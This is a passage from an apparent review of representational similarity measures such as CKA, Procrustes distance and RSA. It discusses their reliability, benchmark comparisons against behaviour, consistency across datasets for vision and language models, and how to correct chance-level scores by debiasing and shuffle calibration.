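Other measures react much less. For the identical copy, CCA stays at 0.99 or above because the moved input affects only one of 100 directions. Mutual kNN hardly changes either, since one input can appear in only a small share of the neighbour lists. A researcher who suspects a problem can remove the inputs with the largest activations and recalculate CKA.

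MohammadReza Davari, Stefan Horoi and colleagues analysed this weakness in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2023). They derived how CKA changes when a subset of the inputs, such as a single outlier or a whole category, moves together. Moving a category can change CKA greatly without making that category harder to separate from the others. In the example above, shifting half the inputs by 20 units in the same direction lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.1, while every distance within each half stays the same.

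Davari's team also manipulated the score deliberately, by modifying networks so that the CKA values between their layers changed substantially while the networks' behaviour changed little. A low CKA score is therefore weak evidence that networks behave differently, unless the researcher has checked what made the score low.

### Artificial data optimised for a high score

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested how much a high similarity score guarantees by creating artificial data that scored highly. They used electrode recordings from five experiments on monkeys. For each recording, they filled a matrix of the same size with random numbers, then adjusted the numbers step by step to raise its similarity to the recording. During this process, they checked whether a linear decoder could recover information about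 the experiment from the artificial data, such as whether the monkey had to attend to colour or motion.

For one of the recordings, the artificial data reached a CKA score close to 1 while the decoder still performed worse than on the real recordings. Linear regression without safeguards against overfitting had the same problem. The score at which the decoder could recover most of the information also varied between recordings. For a version of Procrustes distance rescaled so that 1 means a perfect match, it was about 0.5 for one recording and 0.8 for another, so a fixed threshold for "similar" would be wrong for at least one of them.

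Cloos and colleagues traced the problem to the weight that CKA gives to large principal components. Suppose a recording has two uncorrelated components with variances 9 and 1, and the artificial data reproduce only the larger one. CKA is 9/√82, or 0.99, and the rescaled Procrustes score is 0.80. If the smaller component carries the information about colour and motion, losing it barely lowers the CKA score. When the researchers optimised the two measures together on one dataset, a high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA score, but the Procrustes score could be much lower when CKA was high.

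Optimisation can reach a high score in ways that no trained network would. These experiments therefore show what a score fails to rule out, but give little evidence of how often the problem arises when researchers compare ordinary networks.

### Scores compared with accuracy

Ding and colleagues tested whether differences in similarity scores correspond to differences in what networks can do. Their experiment on deleting principal components from BERT, described earlier, left open whether CKA was too insensitive or the deleted components did not matter. To find out, they trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The classifier was 80% accurate with no components deleted, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy had fallen to 63% by the time CKA detected a change, compared with 70% for Procrustes and 75% for PWCCA.

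PWCCA had the opposite weakness. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random initialisations than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA and, to a lesser extent, Procrustes distance were better at identifying corresponding layers.

The team turned these observations into a general procedure. They collected many representations, took the one with the highest accuracy as a reference, and calculated two numbers for each of the others: its distance from the reference and its gap in accuracy. A good measure should put the representations in roughly the same order as the accuracy gaps do. The table gives Spearman rank correlations for a selection of their tests:

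| What differed between the representations | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: layer and random start | matching questions with answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: random start and deleted components | judging film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: random start of the final training stage | misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: random starts of both training stages | sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
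| BERT: random starts of both training stages | sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14: layer and random start | reading house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | not computed |
| ResNet-14: random start | corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

The accuracy in the first, second and sixth rows is that of a simple classifier trained on the representation. In the other rows, it is the whole network's accuracy on out-of-distribution data. For the misleading sentence pairs, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The two sentences use the same words but differ in meaning, like "the doctor saw the lawyer" and "the lawyer saw the doctor".

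The researchers calculated similarity only on ordinary sentences like those in the training data, but the scores still partly predicted which models would fail on the misleading pairs. That result is encouraging for anyone who lacks examples of the inputs a model will meet later, but it did not hold for antonyms, numbers or corrupted images. Ding's team suggests that one reason is that the networks differed more on the misleading pairs, where accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, than on the other tests.

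No measure was best on every test, but Procrustes was usually close to the best. Ding and colleagues explain this with a simple case in which two representations have the same principal directions and differ only in how far the inputs spread along each. Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences in spread. CCA ignores these differences, while CKA depends on products of squared spreads, so the direction with the largest spread can dominate the result.

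### Six tests of 24 measures

The ReSi benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues tests 24 measures against a wider range of known answers. It uses 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, texts and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

Two of its tests compare similarity with behaviour. The researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random start, and checked whether less similar pairs differed more in accuracy or in the probabilities they gave to each category. Three other tests use groups of five networks, with each group trained differently. Depending on the test, the researchers varied the share of random labels, the reliability of an artificial shortcut that gave away the label, or the amount of distortion applied to the training inputs. Two networks from the same group should be more similar than two from different groups. In the remaining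 test, layers should be less similar the further apart they are in a network.

These are the results for one image network, a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet categories, with 1 as the best possible value in every row:

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.06 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Difference in predicted probabilities | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
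| Random labels | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Distorted training images | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Distance between layers | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

Most measures could distinguish groups of networks, but predicting small behavioural differences between networks from the same training procedure was much harder. A measure could also do well on one architecture and fail on another. PWCCA scored only 0.11 on the layer test here but 1.00 with BERT. On the shortcut test, all five measures were nearly perfect here but scored between 0.32 and 0.64 with BERT.

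Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image networks and eleventh for graph networks. Jaccard similarity ranked first for image networks, although few researchers use this variant of mutual kNN for images and CKA equals or beats it in five of the six rows above. Procrustes ranked in the top half in all three domains.

Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns. Networks from the same group may still work differently inside, and a measure that correctly detects the difference would then get a lower score.

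### Behaviour and family resemblance

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, looked at predictions on individual images as well as overall accuracy. They took 19 vision models, including several untrained ones, and 20 datasets ranging from silhouettes of ImageNet objects to faces and flowers. For each dataset, they trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and compared the models' predictions and errors in several ways. They then correlated the resulting table of behavioural similarities with the table that each representational measure produced:

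| Measure | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity (regression from one model's units to the other's) | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Some of this agreement follows from the study's design. Harvey and colleagues had shown that CKA measures how well linear decoders agree on average, and Bo's team defined behaviour by the output of linear classifiers. The untrained models probably raised the correlations too, because they behave very differently from trained ones and some measures easily distinguish the two.

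Bo and colleagues used a statistic called d′ to measure how well each similarity score separates two groups of models. It is the difference between the average similarity within groups and the average similarity between groups, divided by the typical spread of the scores. For trained and untrained models, d′ was 3.73 with Procrustes, but only 0.57 with CCA and 0.55 with linear predictivity. Soft matching best separated convolutional networks from transformers, with a d′ of 1.61. It pairs up the units of two networks and can split one unit's match among several units in the other network.

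Behavioural measures distinguished the architectures poorly. The best one reached a d′ of only 0.61 for architecture, while even the worst reached 1.68 for training. A similarity measure that easily separates transformers from convolutional networks is therefore detecting differences that mostly don't show in the models' predictions.

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) nevertheless treated the ability to separate families as the goal. They used 35 vision models from six families, which differed in architecture and in whether the models were trained with labels. Averaged over pairs of families, d′ was 3.79 for RSA, 3.61 for soft matching, 3.20 for Procrustes and 2.38 for linear predictivity. They did not test CKA.

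The gaps were larger for some families than the averages suggest. Between convolutional networks trained with and without labels, d′ was 2.37 for RSA but only 0.23 for linear predictivity, which means linear predictivity barely separated them. Linear predictivity allows almost any linear mapping between two networks, so it can miss differences that stricter measures preserve. Wu's team concludes that stricter matching separates families better, but that conclusion is based on three matching measures, since RSA doesn't match units.

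### Why the tests favour different measures

Procrustes has the most consistent record in these tests. It had the highest correlation with behaviour in Bo's study and came close to the best in most of Ding's tests, though it came third of four in Wu's. RSA came first in Wu's study but was unremarkable in ReSi. PWCCA was the best of Ding's three measures at detecting deleted components, but it ranked in the lower half for every domain in ReSi.

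Some of the disagreement is about what should count as the right answer. A measure scores well on Wu's test if it detects how a network was built, and on Bo's if it predicts what the network does. An investigator who suspects one model is a copy of another could reasonably prefer a measure that separates families well. A company that wants a new model to behave like its old one should give more weight to Bo's results.

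Results also depend on the range of models compared. Differences in accuracy are easier to predict between the first and last layers of BERT than between two networks that differ only in their random start. In Ding's experiments, the correlation for Procrustes ranged from 0.89 in one of the tests on BERT's layers to 0.06 for ResNets that differed only in their random start. An average over many tests therefore depends on how many easy ones it includes. The type of difference tested also favours particular measures. Tests that delete small principal components suit PWCCA, which gives small components more weight than CKA does.

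Measures with the same name can also differ in detail. Bo's version of RSA compares the two tables with one kind of rank correlation and Wu's with another. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the researcher first rescales each representation to a standard size. For ResNet-18, the version with rescaling correlated at 0.24 with differences in predicted probabilities, and the version without it at 0.10.

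The choice of test images can decide whether a measure passes. RSA failed to expose the networks that relied on a pixel in Dujmović's experiment, but scored a perfect 1.00 on the shortcut test in ReSi. Dujmović's test images kept the pixel in the position that matched each image's category, so a network that used only the pixel could still arrange the images by category. In ReSi, Klabunde's team put random shortcuts into the test images. This broke the link between shortcut and category, and separated networks that relied on the shortcut to different degrees.

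## Repeating the comparison on other natural datasets

Dujmović's and Klabunde's teams altered their test images, but ordinary photo collections also differ in subject, sharpness and the amount of background around each object. Some researchers have therefore compared the same models on several such collections to see how much of a result carries over.

### Unfamiliar inputs and single categories

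Brown and colleagues, who criticised earlier work as model-centric, studied CKA and Procrustes distance on two other kinds of comparison data. One was out-of-distribution inputs, and the other was inputs that cover only a small part of the variety in the training data, such as a single category.

Either change could in principle reorder the models. Keeping only one category removes the differences between categories, which often make up most of the variation that CKA compares. In the invented example of cats, dogs and trucks, keeping only the cats made a dissimilar pair of models look identical and a similar pair look unrelated. If real networks behaved this way, a ranking based on a whole dataset would be useless for any one category.

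Brown's team found that comparisons between real networks depend less on the dataset. Similarity scores changed with the data, but relative comparisons, such as "model A is more similar to B than model C is", changed little "for reasonable datasets". The survey by Klabunde and colleagues reports a similar result. Changing the input distribution significantly affected CKA and Procrustes scores, but similarity on in-distribution data was significantly correlated with similarity on out-of-distribution data. A significant correlation can still be weak, though, so we can't tell from this how many rankings stay the same.

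Outputs seem to follow a similar pattern. Baek and co-authors (2022) measured how often pairs of ImageNet classifiers agree and found that the ranking of pairs by agreement carried over to out-of-distribution data.

### Similarity consistency over 23 datasets

Finding out which datasets are "reasonable" in Brown's sense takes many of them. Ciernik and colleagues used 23 in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. Their procedure had four steps:

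1. They selected 64 pretrained vision models, with between about 12 million and 1.4 billion parameters.
2. They ran up to 10,000 images from each dataset through every model and recorded the activations of a layer at or near the end of the network.
3. For each dataset, they calculated linear CKA for every pair of models. Since 64 models form 2,016 pairs, each dataset produced a list of 2,016 scores.
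4. They took two datasets at a time and calculated the Pearson correlation between their lists. This correlation is 1 if the scores on one dataset are an exact straight-line function, with positive slope, of the scores on the other.

They call the result similarity consistency, and 23 datasets give 253 values of it. A small example with invented scores for three models shows what it measures:

| Model pair | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
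|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Every score drops by 0.4 from dataset 1 to dataset 2, but the consistency is 1 because the differences between the pairs' scores stay the same. Datasets 1 and 3 have the same average score, but their consistency is −0.85 because the most similar pair on one is the least similar on the other.

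Over all pairs of real datasets, the average was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain why the average is below 1, because the linear CKA scores were stable when Ciernik's team compared six of the models on each of 500 random samples of 10,000 ImageNet images.

A correlation of 0.756 is easier to judge as a success rate. Suppose a researcher picks two pairs of models at random and asks which pair is more similar. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the chance that both datasets give the same answer is

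1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. For 0.756 this is about 77%, and guessing would give 50%. For correlations one standard deviation below and above the average, it is about 72% and 84%. Nearly one comparison in four would therefore come out the other way on a second dataset, though many of those reversals would involve pairs whose scores were close to begin with.

Some of the model pairs are also easy to rank. The 64 models include several close relatives, such as two transformers with the same design and image-text objective, one trained on 400 million image-text pairs and the other on two billion. Such a pair will probably rank near the top on any dataset, which raises the correlation. Consistent with this, scores varied little between datasets for model pairs with a very high or very low average score, and varied most for pairs in the middle of the range.

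High CKA scores might have varied little between datasets only because CKA cannot exceed 1. Ciernik and colleagues stretched the upper end of the scale to check this, and the pattern became more pronounced. A score of 0.5 from a single dataset is therefore a less reliable guide to other datasets than a score of 0.95.

### Training objective or training data

The training objective affected consistency most. Pairs of self-supervised models had the most consistent similarity scores, and pairs of a self-supervised model and another kind were also more consistent than average. Pairs of an image-text model and a supervised model were the least consistent. Architecture had little effect, but models of similar size gave somewhat more consistent scores than models of very different sizes.

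On natural photographs, image-text models were the most similar to each other. Self-supervised models were less similar but consistent across datasets, in that pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on others. The similarity between supervised models depended most on the dataset. They were very similar on photographs of pets and much less similar on ImageNet.

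Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training with labels or captions fits a model's features to particular categories, and that these features don't carry over to images outside those categories. Two less interesting explanations they offer are that the layers they recorded from self-supervised models may be further from the models' final task, and that the self-supervised models were trained on very different tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from pictures or filling in missing patches.

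That variety of tasks could raise the correlation by itself. Suppose each score is the sum of a stable part, which is the same on every dataset, and a dataset-specific part with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the stable parts in a group of model pairs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between two datasets is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. If their standard deviation is only 0.1, the correlation is 0.5. A group of models that are all about equally similar, as the image-text models tended to be, would look inconsistent even if its scores changed no more between datasets than other groups' scores did.

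The effect of the objective is also hard to separate from the effect of the training data. Counting the models by both gives:

| Objective | ImageNet (1,000 or 21,000 categories) | 142 to 700 million images | Billions of image-text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-supervised | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Image-text | 0 | 7 | 7 |

No image-text model was trained on the same data as any supervised model, so the low consistency between those two groups could come from the data, the objective or both. Training data is less likely to confound the comparison between self-supervised and supervised models, since most of the models in both groups were trained on some version of ImageNet.

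Ciernik and colleagues ran a more controlled check with six reference models, using a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each of the three objectives. They compared each reference model with every group. For all six, consistency was highest with the self-supervised group, even when the reference model was supervised or had learned from captions. This rules out architecture and size as the main cause, but the reference models still differed in their training data.

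Another experiment varied only the training data. It used four convolutional architectures, each with one version trained on ImageNet and another on the scene photographs of Places365. Similarities among the scene-trained networks were more consistent across the 23 datasets than similarities among the ImageNet-trained networks. The result is tentative because four networks form only six pairs, but it suggests that training data affects consistency when the training sets differ in subject and not just in size.

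The choice of similarity measure matters here too. When Ciernik's team used a version of CKA that gives most weight to nearby inputs, pairs of supervised models became more consistent than pairs of image-text models, though the training objective was still the most influential factor.

### Datasets that disagree with the rest

Ciernik's team sorted the 23 datasets into four types. Multi-domain natural datasets, such as ImageNet and CIFAR-10, cover many kinds of things, and single-domain natural datasets cover one kind, such as flowers or cars. Specialised datasets contain satellite or medical images. Structured datasets include images of textures and facial expressions.

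Consistency was higher between datasets of the same type than between types, and highest among the multi-domain photographs. Photographs of aircraft, scans of the retina, and microscope images of tissue had low consistency with almost all the other datasets. Among self-supervised models, only the aircraft photographs clearly differed from the rest.

Results on ImageNet were also somewhat inconsistent with those on other datasets, especially CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are much smaller and blurrier. This complicates comparisons within the model-centric literature, much of which uses these datasets. Kornblith and Morcos drew their main conclusions from CIFAR-10, while Li's team used ImageNet. If two such studies disagree about which networks are alike, the difference in images may be one reason.

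An image's background may affect the comparison as much as its subject. Pascal VOC 2007 contains 20 kinds of objects, but this study used pictures cropped tightly around a single object. When image-text models were compared with supervised ones, the similarities on this dataset were inconsistent with those on ImageNet and closer to the pattern for datasets with a single subject. Ciernik's team attributes this to the missing backgrounds.

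For image-text models paired with supervised ones, consistency was lower among natural datasets than among specialised and structured ones, so it doesn't always decline as images become less like the training data. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that ordinary photographs bring out what each kind of model learned from its labels or captions, whereas both rely on more general features for unfamiliar images. We therefore can't predict whether a ranking will hold on tissue images from how unusual those images look.

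### Scores that change and an order that mostly holds

In both Brown's and Ciernik's studies, the similarity scores changed with the data, but the relative order of the model pairs mostly held. The teams' conclusions were less alike. Brown's team concluded that similarity measures are a promising tool for analysing real-world models, while Ciernik's team concluded that "pairwise similarities rarely transfer from one dataset to another".

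Ciernik and colleagues describe the ordering as "largely consistent" before reaching their more pessimistic conclusion. Both statements can be true if the conclusion refers to the scores. If it refers to the order, "rarely" is hard to reconcile with an average correlation of 0.756. The word fits particular combinations better, such as image-text models paired with supervised ones, or almost any comparison that involves the aircraft or the medical images.

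The remaining difference is largely that Brown's claim covers only reasonable datasets, while the average of 0.756 includes pairings as remote as pets and retinas. A researcher who measures a CKA of 0.8 between two models on ImageNet shouldn't expect the same value on another collection. But if the two models are among the most similar pairs on ImageNet, they will probably be among the more similar pairs on other broad collections of photographs. A hospital that wants to know how similar models are on tissue images should measure it on those images.

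### Similarity and gaps in accuracy

How well similarity predicts accuracy also depends on the dataset. For each dataset, Ciernik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on every model's representations. They defined the performance gap between two models as the absolute difference in their accuracies, and correlated this gap with CKA across all pairs of models. A strongly negative correlation means that the more similar two models are, the smaller their performance gap tends to be.

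The correlation was strongly negative on most single-domain datasets, but not on photographs of house numbers. It was weakest on ImageNet and consistently weak on the satellite and medical images. The structured datasets resembled the single-domain ones, but there were only three.

Ciernik's team thinks much of this depends on how many strategies work on each dataset. A model can recognise a boat by its hull or by the water around it, so two accurate models can represent ImageNet pictures quite differently. Fewer strategies work for telling flower species apart, because the pictures all have similar surroundings and the classes differ in a few details. Some of the models had also trained on ImageNet, and may have learned features that work well only there. But the categories overlap, and nobody has measured how much context each dataset offers, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

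According to Ciernik's team, whether the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds depends on the dataset. Their results don't test it directly, because Huh's team related similarity to performance over many tasks and relied on mutual kNN, having seen only a weak trend with CKA. Huh's team would therefore have expected roughly the weak relationship that CKA showed on ImageNet. The results on flowers and pets are more surprising, because CKA did track performance there.

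### Early layers and late layers

Ciernik's experiments used layers at or near the end of each network. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared ImageNet-trained convolutional networks at every depth. They used ordinary ImageNet pictures first, then 17 out-of-distribution variants that share the same 16 broad categories. They measured similarity as the correlation between two networks' activations after rotating one set to best match the other.

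In the early layers, the networks were almost as similar on the unfamiliar images as on the ordinary ones. The later layers diverged, and more so the further the images were from the training distribution. Kapoor's team attributes this to early layers detecting edges and corners, which occur in any picture, while later layers respond to more abstract features that training has tuned to a particular task. Conclusions about early layers are therefore safer to generalise than conclusions about late ones, and Ciernik's figures may overstate how much the dataset matters for a network as a whole.

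Some of the agreement in early layers may come from the pictures rather than from anything the networks learned, as it did in Cui's near-random networks. Kapoor's team also tracked networks during training and found that most of the eventual similarity appeared within the first pass through the training images, well before accuracy was high. They take this as a sign that image statistics and network design drive much of the similarity. Its early appearance is evidence against explanations that rely on the difficulty of the finished task, such as contravariance.

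Similarity between networks also correlated with accuracy on the out-of-distribution images, but only in the later layers. This doesn't show that one causes the other, since heavy distortion could easily lower both.

An average over a dataset can't show whether similarity dropped on all the inputs or only on the unfamiliar ones. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) uses a measure that scores each input separately. In one experiment, the researchers altered 10% of the images in a test set, then compared networks that differed only in their random initialization. For several kinds of alteration, the altered images had lower similarity scores than the unaltered ones. A small share of unfamiliar inputs in a mixed dataset can therefore account for much of the disagreement between networks.

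Similarity can be higher on unusual images. The self-supervised models in Ciernik's study were most similar to each other on satellite and tissue images, which look nothing like the photographs most of them had learned from. One possible reason is that the models inherit a common pattern from the images themselves, an effect that Cui and colleagues corrected for. In their tests on corrupted images, the correction helped most with corruptions that changed the images most, such as reduced contrast, and less with milder ones such as zoom blur. The correction is more important when comparing scores across datasets, because the datasets themselves may account for some of the difference.

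### The layers of a single network on unfamiliar data

Out-of-distribution data can also change how similar the layers within one network are to each other. Brown and colleagues reported that the similarity between layers of the same model followed a pattern linked to depth, and thought this pattern might help explain how networks process such data.

*Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys* (Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues, 2023) used networks that estimate, from a map of a simulated universe, the share of matter in it (Ωm) and how strongly that matter clumps together (σ8). The maps came from two simulation programs, TNG and SIMBA, which model gas differently, so a network trained on maps from one may fail on maps from the other. The researchers ran 50 maps through each network and calculated CKA between every pair of its layers.

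| Type of map | Trained on | Tested on | R² for Ωm | R² for σ8 | CKA between different layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas temperature | TNG | TNG | 0.99 | 0.98 | low |
| Gas temperature | TNG | SIMBA | 0.16 | −10.61 | much higher |
| Total matter | SIMBA | SIMBA | 0.99 | 0.98 | fairly low |
| Total matter | SIMBA | TNG | 0.99 | 0.98 | about the same |

R² is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than always giving the average, and negative for anything worse. The temperature network failed on SIMBA maps, where its layers became much more alike, as if most of them had stopped changing the representation. The matter network succeeded on both kinds of map, and the pattern of similarity among its layers hardly changed.

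If this held generally, a user could spot a failing network without knowing the right answers, which nobody knows for the real universe. But the study compares only two cases, and the two sets of matter maps also looked more alike than the two sets of temperature maps. The pattern among the layers may therefore reflect how far the data shifted rather than whether the network succeeded.

Another, simpler possibility is that a few unusually hot SIMBA maps dominate the scores, much as some images cause the block structure in large networks. Removing those maps would test this.

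Gondhalekar and colleagues suggest that a single layer could replace layers with such similar representations. That seems risky here, because the layers look redundant only on data where the network performs poorly. On the TNG maps, where the network worked well, the same layers had dissimilar representations.

### An informal test on ImageNet-O and random images

*TL;DR: Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds on out-of-distribution data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines whether the convergence that Huh's team reported comes from overlap in the models' training data. It repeats part of the analysis with image classifiers on ImageNet-O, which contains photographs from outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The post reports that alignment scores were still strongly correlated on ImageNet-O, but much less so on randomly generated images. It concludes that the models probably share a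 structure that reflects the real world.

The post's evidence is much weaker than its title suggests. The post gives its results as plots, and a commenter asked how the author had calculated the correlations. An earlier version, *Exploring the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Beyond In-Distribution Data*, describes them as correlations of alignment scores "across various metrics". If so, the correlations show that different measures rank the model pairs in a similar order, which could happen whether or not the models are similar.

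ImageNet-O is also a mild test because its pictures are ordinary photographs of real things. A model trained on the 21,000-category version of ImageNet, or on millions of web images, may well have seen similar things. The result for random images may simply reflect small fluctuations in the scores. If all the models respond to noise in nearly the same way, or in unrelated ways, the scores for all pairs will be close together, and these fluctuations will decide the ranking.

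### Changing the text for language models

Two studies from 2026 compare language models on several kinds of text. The first, *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026), uses CKA to compare 23 models from eight families on four sets of prompts: encyclopedia text (WikiText), school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), and questions designed to elicit common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). It covers 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself. Scores from GSM8K and WikiText agreed relatively poorly. How the pairs rank by similarity depends partly on the subject matter, as it does with photographs and medical scans.

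Their main score averages CKA over every pairing of a layer from one model with a layer from the other. Even a model paired with itself therefore scores below 1, because its early layers differ from its late ones. On WikiText, the highest score was 0.92, for phi-4 paired with itself. A model whose representation changes little from layer to layer tends to score higher, and the astronomy study suggests that such changes can depend on the inputs too. Potter's team also used a version that matches each layer with its best counterpart, so identical models score 1.

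To test whether similar models cooperate better, Potter and colleagues had the pairs play games. In one, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner had to guess the secret word. The predicted number of correct guesses was about 66% higher for the pair most similar on WikiText than for the least similar pair. Similarity on encyclopedia text therefore helped predict behaviour in a quite different setting. Similarity in the early layers was most strongly associated with cooperation, whereas in Kapoor's image networks only the later layers tracked accuracy on unfamiliar data.

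In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) varied the text in a more controlled way. They compared 16 language models using RSA on the second-to-last layer. Two large collections of web text gave similar results, with an average score of about 0.53. A set of sentences from an earlier study gave lower scores.

They then built groups of sentences that had one property in common. Each group consisted of a starting sentence and 50 related ones, and there were 150 groups for each property. The comparison score of 0.48 comes from the starting sentences alone, which were as varied as ordinary text:

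| What the sentences in a group share | Average RSA between models |
|---|---|
| The underlying task or correct answer | 0.52 |
| Meaning, in different words | 0.50 |
| Nothing in particular (starting sentences) | 0.48 |
| The surrounding discourse | 0.46 |
| The relations described, with different people or things | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form, with different words and meaning | 0.33 |

Restricting the inputs to sentences with the same meaning, a bit like restricting photographs to one category, barely changed the average similarity. Only restricting them to sentences with the same grammar lowered it a lot, and this gave the lowest score at every layer and with two other measures. Sentences with the same grammar can still be about anything, so a lack of variety in topic doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps the models' representations are similar on ordinary text partly because they all encode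 differences in sentence form, which disappear when every sentence has the same form.

The scores in the table are averages over model pairs, so the table shows how similar the models are on average for each kind of text, but not whether the same pairs are the most similar on every kind. Two kinds of text could both average 0.50 and still rank the pairs in opposite orders.

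## Changing the number, density and familiarity of the inputs

The comparisons above changed the source of the inputs. A score can also change when a researcher keeps the same source but draws more inputs from it, or draws inputs that appeared more often in the models' training. This is partly due to chance, because two unrelated models score above zero on most measures, by an amount that depends on the number of inputs.

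### What unrelated models score by chance

Suppose two layers each have *d* units with variance 1, and all the units are independent of one another. Over *n* inputs, any two units will still correlate slightly by chance, and the square of this correlation averages 1/(n − 1). The numerator of linear CKA sums these squares over all d² pairs of units, one from each layer, so unrelated layers can score high when they are wide and the inputs are few. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the score expected by chance grows in proportion to d/n.

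Chance also raises the scores of models that do have something in common. For layers of this simple kind, if *c* is the CKA that two models would have with unlimited inputs, then roughly

CKA on n inputs ≈ (c + d/n) / (1 + d/n)

| Units per input (d/n) | Unrelated models (c = 0) | Related models (c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

By this formula, two 1,000-unit layers with c = 0.2 would score 0.60 on 1,000 inputs and 0.27 on 10,000. Anyone comparing CKA scores across datasets should therefore check that the datasets are the same size.

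In real layers a few directions usually carry most of the variation, which makes the chance score lower than the width suggests. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA when the inputs of one model are paired at random with those of the other:

chance CKA = √(P_X · P_Y) / (n − 1), where P = (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

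The variances are measured along a layer's principal components, and P is roughly the number of components that matter. A layer with one component of variance 100 and a hundred components of variance 1 has a P of only about 4.

The chance score for mutual kNN doesn't depend on width. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's *k* neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the other. The expected overlap is therefore k/(n − 1), or about 0.0098 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. RSA has a chance score near zero because it is a correlation. The chance score for Procrustes similarity rises with width, much as it does for CKA.

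### Debiased CKA

Most of the inflation in CKA comes from the diagonals of the two tables of dot products. Each diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is large and positive in every model, so the diagonals match whatever the models have learned. Debiased CKA sets them to zero. If K and L are the two tables with zeros on the diagonal, the numerator becomes

h(K, L) = S − 2R/(n − 2) + T/((n − 1)(n − 2))

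S is the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L. R is the sum, over all inputs, of the input's row total in K times its row total in L. T is the grand total of K times the grand total of L. The terms in R and T do the centring. The score is h(K, L) divided by the square root of h(K, K) × h(L, L).

Shi and co-authors note that debiased CKA averages exactly zero at any width when the pairings are random. Individual values can therefore be slightly negative, and with 1,024 inputs they are typically about 0.0014 above or below zero.

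### Calibration by shuffling

Debiasing of this kind needs a separate derivation for each measure, and mutual kNN has none. Gröger's team proposed a procedure that works for any measure with a known maximum:

1. Calculate the score between X and Y as usual.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that the first model's activations for a cat photo now stand beside the second model's activations for some other photo, and calculate the score again.
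3. Repeat the shuffle at least 200 times. The resulting scores show what the measure gives when the inputs no longer correspond.
4. Sort the real score and the shuffled scores together and find the threshold τ that about 5% of them exceed. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st lowest of 201 scores.
5. Rescale the real score to (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if it falls below τ.

A CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52 becomes 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

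The procedure needs an extra step when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. Two models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 scores, and the highest of 768 chance scores is well above a typical one. Deeper models have more layer pairs, so they tend to look more alike. To correct for this, researchers apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, recalculate all 768 scores and keep the highest. They repeat this with new shuffles and set the threshold from the resulting maxima. In simulations by Gröger's team with unrelated layers, the uncorrected maximum CKA rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128. Calibrating each layer pair separately before taking the maximum left some inflation, while calibrating the maximum itself removed it.

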